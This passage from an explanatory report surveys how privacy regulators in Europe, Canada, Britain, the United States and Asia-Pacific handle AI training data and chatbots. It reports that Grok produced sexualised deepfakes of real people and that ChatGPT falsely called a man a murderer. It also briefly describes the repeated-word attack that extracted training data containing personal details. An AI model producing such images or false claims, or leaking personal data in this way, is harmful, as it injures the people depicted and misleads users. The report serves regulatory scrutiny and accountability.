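A separate inquiry concerns the pictures Grok produces. In January 2026 X users found that Grok would edit photographs to undress people on request. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) reports that it put women in transparent bikinis and that, according to researchers, some images appeared to include children. X introduced restrictions, but they did not satisfy European authorities. French prosecutors searched its Paris offices, the European Commission investigated it under the EU's rules on online platforms, and British regulators opened their own cases.

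A fake nude of a real person is personal data, as is a false statement about them. On 17 February the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it would examine whether X had a legal basis for processing people's data for such images, had built privacy protection into the system and had assessed the risks as the GDPR requires. Neither Grok inquiry has led to a publicly reported decision.

#### Private messages

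X and the DPC clashed again in November 2026, over X's AI agent, Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing Politico, reports that X had trained models on information the agent had gathered about other people. X suspended this use of the data after the DPC asked it to.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several other companies, which it did not name, had similar plans to train models on data that their agents and other personalised tools extracted from private messages. They have now committed not to. A user who connects an agent to her email exposes everyone who has written to her, and those people probably don't know the agent exists. The DPC said outright that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, a much firmer position than it has taken on public posts. Several companies also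 promised not to train on special category data, but talks on that continue.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland had requested, on 17 December 2024. The Board's chair was Anu Talus, Finland's data protection ombudsman, whom the members had elected in 2023 for five years. The opinion is not strictly binding, but if one authority ignores it, another can ask the Board for a binding decision. The Board set out how to assess a model and left each authority to judge particular companies.

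#### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and nobody can demand that the developer delete their data from it. Some developers hoped that the Board would treat all models this way. The Board decided that a developer has to show that two things are very unlikely, considering all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

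- that anyone could extract from the model the personal data of people in the training set
- that a user could obtain such data by prompting the model, deliberately or by accident

A developer can support its case with evidence of how it selected and cleaned the data, which techniques it used to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks in testing.

Fuchs had taken a different view five months earlier, in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to capture how tokens relate to one another. Fuchs argued that the finished model contains no record of Marta Weiss, the migraine patient in the earlier example, only numbers that make some tokens more likely to follow others. A model may occasionally reproduce a passage from its training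 data, but Fuchs did not think this proved that it stores personal data, especially since extracting such passages can take disproportionate effort.

Fuchs accepted that the GDPR covers training and the chatbot's answers. But if the model stores no personal data, Weiss cannot ask anyone to remove her from it, and a company can lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

The Board's approach fits the evidence better. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually output passages from its training data, some containing real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, so the extraction did not take disproportionate effort. OpenAI has since blocked this method, and a newer model might well pass the Board's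 test, but its developer would have to demonstrate that.

#### The legitimate interests test

The Board confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests for training if they pass a three-step test. Suppose Weiss has also posted publicly on a social network since 2012, and the network wants to train a chatbot on its users' public posts.

1. **Interest.** The network needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. A chatbot that assists users would qualify. A vague hope that the posts may be useful one day would not.
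2. **Necessity.** The network must have no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. If it could build an equally good chatbot from the last three years' posts, or from posts without names, it should not use everything Weiss has written since 2012.
3. **Balance.** The network's interest must not be outweighed by Weiss's rights. In 2012 she could expect strangers to read her posts, but hardly that a company would train a chatbot on them. The network can improve its position by telling her well in advance, letting her object without giving a reason and filtering out sensitive posts.

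A developer that scrapes the same posts from outside would find the last step harder, because it has no easy way to reach Weiss. The Board suggested that scrapers leave out sensitive websites and those that prohibit scraping, and let people opt out in advance. Weiss's sister, who has no account but appears in Weiss's posts, would probably not hear from either company.

Training on Weiss's posts about her migraines would still require the exception for special category data. The Board did not work out how that exception applies to training, although any large collection of posts will include such data.

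A German court has applied the test to Meta. In May 2025, a few days before Meta's training was due to start, a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused, finding that Meta was pursuing a legitimate interest, had no equally effective alternative and had taken enough steps to protect users. The decision favours developers, but the court made it after a summary review in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind courts or regulators in other countries.

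#### If the training was unlawful

Besides issuing fines and other orders, an authority can make a developer delete a model that it trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the developer uses it, the authority has to judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. A different company that adopts such a model is expected to make appropriate checks first, such as whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the model is truly anonymous, the breach does not affect its later use. Developers therefore have a lot to gain from proving anonymity, which gives authorities good reason to examine such claims closely.

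### What the other authorities add

France's CNIL, under Marie-Laure Denis, has produced some of the most practical guidance. In 2024 and 2025 it published how-to sheets that take developers through the GDPR step by step. It advises developers who scrape data to decide beforehand what to collect, delete irrelevant data straight away and skip websites that block scrapers.

The Dutch authority, which Aleid Wolfsen has chaired since 2016, also coordinates how Dutch regulators supervise algorithms, so its work extends well beyond privacy. Before the October 2025 election, it tested the voting advice of four chatbots. In 56% of cases, their top recommendation was one of the same two parties, whatever views the user expressed.

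In April 2023, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, asked the European Data Protection Board to discuss ChatGPT, and the Board set up a task force. The AEPD, which Lorenzo Cotino took over in 2025, has also pursued individuals. In 2025 it fined someone €2,000 for spreading AI-generated nude images of children from the town of Almendralejo.

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, where Line Coll became director in 2022, runs a sandbox in which organisations develop AI projects with advice from its staff. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Datatilsynet on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it could search the web. noyb argued that the false data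 might still be in the model, though on Fuchs's view of models there would be nothing in it to correct.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions. His term ended in December 2024, but he stayed on when the European Parliament and the member states backed different candidates, and he was still in office in April 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS*. His AI unit surveyed the systems that EU institutions use. His office's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports growing use of generative AI and increasing reliance on off-the-shelf tools. The office has also started a pilot sandbox.

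### The AI Act and the proposed GDPR changes

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It checks whether developers document their models, have a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, control serious risks. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The Act leaves the GDPR intact, so the AI Office cannot excuse a developer from privacy law, and privacy regulators cannot enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

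National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with these models. Privacy regulators supervise some of them, mainly high-risk AI used by police, border and judicial authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep. Ireland has made the DPC one of these bodies, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*. Ireland has yet to pass the legislation that will give the DPC its supervision and enforcement powers under the Act, according to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*.

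In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and people would have an unconditional right to object. A new exception would cover special category data that stays in a training set despite the developer's efforts to remove it, which would fill the gap that the Board left. The Board and Wiewiórowski's office were more worried about the proposal's narrower definition of personal data, and in February 2026 they urged lawmakers to reject it. The changes need the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, and developers have to pass the existing test until then.

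### Is Irish supervision too soft?

Critics have long accused the DPC of being too close to the companies it regulates. Sweeney's appointment added to this criticism because she had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. The DPC also supervises companies in private, so outsiders do not see the risk assessments, and it relies heavily on companies to evaluate their own safeguards.

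Unpaid fines are the most common evidence for the charge that the DPC is afraid of large companies, but they are weak evidence. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the DPC's fines at about €4.5 billion, of which companies have paid barely €20 million. The DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies appeal. A regulator afraid of large companies would also not have imposed €4.5 billion in fines. Stronger evidence for the charge is that none of the fines the DPC imposed in 2025 concerned AI training.

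The commitments vary in value. Better notices and forms, which make up most of what Meta and OpenAI conceded, help only people who read them. LinkedIn's cuts to its training data protect everyone concerned, as does the promise not to train on private messages. The DPC obtained that promise from several companies at once and, unlike in X's case, before the training began. A formal inquiry would probably have taken years to achieve the same, but the DPC refuses to name the companies, which makes it hard for others to check whether they keep the promise.

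Negotiation also leaves open the main legal question, whether training on public posts is lawful. Meta can train on Europeans' public posts because the DPC has not stopped it, but the DPC has been careful not to call the training lawful. Its inquiry into X's use of public posts could answer this, but it has not produced a decision after 20 months.

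## What have privacy regulators done in Britain, North America and Asia-Pacific?

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators announced that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained ChatGPT on text from public web pages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has so far avoided ruling on that kind of training. The Canadian regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem, and none of them fined it. Regulators in Britain and Asia-Pacific have also mostly preferred advice to penalties, while the United States has made several companies delete their models.

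### Canada's findings on OpenAI

Philippe Dufresne, a lawyer who became Canada's Privacy Commissioner in 2022, opened an investigation in April 2023 after someone complained that OpenAI had used their data without consent. A month later he replaced it with one run jointly with Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own privacy laws for businesses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Investigators interviewed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and tested both models in a laboratory. OpenAI disputed their jurisdiction, partly because it had no employees in Canada before ChatGPT's launch.

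Canadian law relies on consent and has no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis. It lets companies use certain "publicly available" information without consent, but regulations define that term narrowly, and most web pages fall outside it. OpenAI argued instead that people had given implied consent.

Canadian privacy regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal data for it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the data used in the first stage of training came from public web pages, including social media and discussion forums where people write about their health, their politics and their children. OpenAI had excluded some websites, such as pornographic ones, but had done too little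 to remove personal data from the rest.

The federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators also rejected the argument about implied consent. In their view, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not expect it to be used that way, and few people expected a company to train a chatbot on their old posts. They reached the same conclusion about users' conversations with ChatGPT. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not documented how it informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent.

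The investigation found several other problems:

- OpenAI's privacy notices did not make clear that its training data included blogs, forums and social media.
- OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but not on facts about people, and its warnings to users were not prominent enough.
- People who asked for their data often could not get it. If OpenAI could not verify that information was about the person asking, for example because the name was common, it would only tell them whether the name appeared in its training data.
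- OpenAI launched the models without a final policy on deleting personal data, and set no time limit for keeping the pages it had scraped.

The regulators used a statement by an OpenAI cofounder against the company. The cofounder had told a magazine that OpenAI worried before the launch about ChatGPT making things up, but released it because the company's limited tests suggested that rival models were worse.

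### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes during the investigation. It retired both models, adopted a formal retention policy and built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also added a web search feature that lets users check ChatGPT's sources. It then promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their conversations, to make its data exports easier to read, and to test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children. The last deadline for these promises passed on 6 November 2026. OpenAI must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met them all.

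The regulators had wanted OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums, and to train future models on personal data only with valid consent. OpenAI promised neither. The filter is probably its most valuable concession, because it protects people who have never heard of the investigation. But the regulators did not test the newer models, so their confidence in the filter seems to depend largely on OpenAI's account of it.

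They also disagreed about whether these changes were enough:

| Regulator | Has OpenAI resolved the complaint? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Yes, if it keeps its promises | The changes greatly reduce the remaining risk to people |
| British Columbia | No | OpenAI cannot obtain the consent that the law requires for scraped data |
| Alberta | No | Same as British Columbia |
| Quebec | Partly, but not on consent or retention | OpenAI should exclude users' conversations from training by default, and tell users about long-term storage or anonymise the data |

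The regulators attribute the split to differences in their laws. The federal law is more general, which let Dufresne's office balance privacy against businesses' need for data. The laws of British Columbia and Alberta are more specific about consent, and their regulators felt these laws did not let them do the same.

One of the federal office's arguments was that people now know more about AI training, so they can more reasonably expect companies to use their posts for it. This argument is weak because it lets a company make a practice more acceptable by continuing it until people notice. It also doesn't justify using posts from 2019, when people knew less. If, as British Columbia and Alberta hold, OpenAI can never obtain consent for scraped data, any model built on such data would appear to break their laws, yet neither regulator ordered OpenAI to stop.

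### Why Canada did not fine OpenAI

White reports in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws* that the regulators made recommendations instead of imposing penalties because OpenAI cooperated. But Dufresne could not have imposed penalties anyway, because he has no power to fine a company or order it to do anything. The three provincial regulators can issue orders. Quebec's has also been able to impose large penalties since September 2023, but OpenAI had trained both models by then. Quebec's regulator has reserved the right to issue orders later.

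Dufresne faced the same limit in June 2026, when he found that Grok's sexual deepfakes broke Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

Four days after the Grok finding, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would create a regulator with much stronger powers. According to the Government of Canada (2026), the new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, the maximum would be 25 million dollars or 5%. But the bill would take supervision of businesses away from Dufresne's office, which had just spent three years investigating OpenAI.

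In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the stronger powers and noted the transfer without objecting to it. Geist was more critical, arguing in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026) that the new commission would have too much to do, since it would also be responsible for online safety. The bill was still before Parliament in September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Meanwhile, Dufresne continues to supervise businesses. On 23 November he announced a consultation on companies that use personal data to set individual prices (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information*, 2026).

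### Britain under Denham and Edwards

Elizabeth Denham, Britain's Information Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, addressed AI companies' use of data well before ChatGPT. In July 2017 she ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerted doctors to kidney injury. Patients had not been properly told about this use of their records and would not have expected it. Denham made the trust sign an undertaking to establish a legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, but did not fine it. The case closed in 2019 after the trust had completed these steps.

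In the Royal Free case, Denham ruled against the hospital, because it was legally responsible for the data, and not against an AI company, as people often remember. Streams also did not use machine learning at the time.

In 2020 her office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. They advised organisations to tell people why a system reached its result, who is responsible for the system, what data it used, and what the organisation did to make it fair and safe. For example, a bank that turns down a loan application could tell the applicant which facts counted against them and whom to ask for a review. Organisations must comply with the law behind the guidance, but the guidance itself is not binding.

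Denham's largest AI case was against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. She investigated it jointly with Australia's regulator and, in her last days in office, proposed a fine of just over £17 million. Her successor, John Edwards, previously New Zealand's privacy commissioner, reduced the fine to about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered Clearview to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned the fine and the order in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and similar bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British privacy law could apply to Clearview and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

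Edwards argued that the size of a regulator's fines is a poor measure of its impact, and he handled chatbots accordingly. In October 2023 his office provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app, to users, including children aged 13 to 17. The office threatened to stop Snap from offering the chatbot in Britain. Snap rewrote its risk assessment, and in May 2024 the office closed the case without a penalty. The new assessment was better, but it is less clear how much safer the chatbot became as a result.

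In 2024 Edwards's office also held a five-part consultation on generative AI. It concluded that developers who scrape the web for training data would realistically have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, much as the European Data Protection Board did the same month. It told developers to show why they could not get the data another way, such as by licensing it from publishers who had told people how their data would be used. LinkedIn suspended AI training on British users' data in September 2024 after the office raised concerns. Meta went ahead with its training after making it easier for users to object, but the office said it had not approved Meta's plans.

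The two commissioners differed less than it seems. Denham was quicker to make a formal finding, but she did not fine the Royal Free, and Edwards did fine Clearview. His toughest case on generative AI came late, in February 2026, when his office opened a formal investigation into X and its AI company, xAI, over Grok's sexualised images. There is no public report of a decision.

Edwards resigned in June 2026 after an investigation into his conduct found a case to answer. According to Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026), he accepted that he had sometimes shown poor judgement and made inappropriate jokes that caused offence.

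On 30 September the Information Commission replaced his office, under a law Parliament passed in 2025. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains that the old law gave all the powers to one commissioner, whereas the new Commission's members are collectively responsible for its decisions. The powers have not changed. Paul Arnold leads the Commission as interim chief executive, alongside seven non-executive members. The government was still recruiting a chair when the Commission took over. An independent review of its culture and governance should report in early 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026).

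### How the Federal Trade Commission makes companies delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap with its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits.

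This power covers less than the GDPR. Under this law, a developer that scraped Marta Weiss's post would not need a legal basis, and she could not demand a copy of her data. But if the migraine forum had promised to keep its members' posts private and then sold them to a developer, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. But it can negotiate or impose an order that typically lasts 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Since 2019, some of these orders have required companies to delete both the data they wrongly obtained and the algorithms they built with it. Otherwise a company could delete the data and keep most of what it had gained.

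Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But the feature was on by default for most users, and they could not turn it off. The company used some of the photos to develop facial recognition technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a settlement announced in January 2021, it agreed to delete the photos and the models it had trained on them.

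#### Khan and Ferguson

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, used this remedy more widely. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete any algorithms built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC could seek a penalty in this case because a separate law protects children's data.

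In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified thousands of customers as likely shoplifters, and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The company also had to delete the images and any models built from them. This went beyond the earlier cases, which were mainly about broken promises about data, because the main problem was how Rite Aid used the technology.

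Khan also opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, which covered false statements about people and the leak of March 2023. It has not led to a public case. The FTC has not yet made any developer of a leading language model delete its model, so nobody knows whether the remedy would work against one that cost billions of dollars and has millions of users.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner under Khan, became chair in January 2025. He thinks the FTC should punish companies that lie about AI, but not those whose tools other people might misuse. In 2024 Khan's majority ordered Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, to stop offering a feature that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, because Rytr's users could post them as fake reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that the tool also had legitimate uses, and in December 2025 the FTC under his leadership cancelled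 the order.

Ferguson has still brought AI cases. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. That September he demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, about how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Khan and Ferguson therefore agree more about children and false advertising than about how far the law on unfairness extends.

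The FTC is also less independent than most privacy regulators. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California comes closest to having a European-style privacy regulator. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020, and Tom Kemp became its executive director in 2025. Its rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

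The rules apply to companies that do business in California and either have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, trade in the personal data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about work, housing, education, healthcare or financial services.

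A large company in Los Angeles that lets software reject job applicants has to tell them beforehand that it uses the software and what for. It generally has to let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If an applicant asks, the company also has to explain how the software reached its result about them.

The company can avoid these duties by having an employee make the decision. That employee must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to decide differently.

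Earlier drafts also covered software that played a key part in a person's decision, which would have included many ordinary scoring tools. They would have let people opt out of targeted advertising based on their behaviour and of having their data used to train certain AI systems. The agency's board dropped these parts in 2025 after objections from businesses, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom, who worried about the cost and about the agency regulating AI in general. A company that uses personal data to train software for these decisions still has to assess the risks, but Weiss cannot use the rules to keep her data out of the training set.

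### Guidance instead of penalties in Asia-Pacific

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, then chaired by Mieko Tanno, warned OpenAI in June 2023, two months after Italy's stop order. The commission told the company not to collect sensitive data without permission and to explain in Japanese why it uses people's data. It did not find that OpenAI had broken the law, and ChatGPT stayed available.

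Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission is part of a government agency that also promotes the technology industry. In March 2024 it published advisory guidelines on AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The guidelines explain when a company may train such a system on personal data without asking for consent, for example to improve its own products. A Singaporean online shop can therefore often train a product recommendation system on its customers' purchase histories without asking them.

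In June 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung Lai-ling, published a voluntary model framework for organisations that buy AI systems. It advises them to assess the risks and to keep more human oversight where the risks are higher. Her office then checked 60 organisations and reported in 2025 that 48 used AI and that it had found no breaches. That is mildly reassuring, but the checks covered organisations that use AI rather than the companies that train the largest models.

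Australia's regulator can ask a court for penalties of 50 million Australian dollars or more, but its best-known inquiry into AI training ended without a penalty. I-MED, a radiology company, had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai, which used them to train diagnostic software. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the inquiry in 2025 because I-MED had removed enough identifying details that the scans no longer counted as personal information. Her decision gave other companies an example of how to train on medical data lawfully.

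New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, has gone beyond guidance and issued a binding code. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which took effect in November 2025, applies to organisations that use technology such as facial recognition. A supermarket that wants to scan shoppers' faces must show that the benefits are proportionate to the intrusion, put safeguards in place and tell people about the scanning. The code also restricts the use of biometrics to guess people's emotions or ethnicity. Webster cannot fine a supermarket for breaching the code, but he can order it to comply. If it ignores the order, the maximum fine is 10,000 New Zealand dollars.
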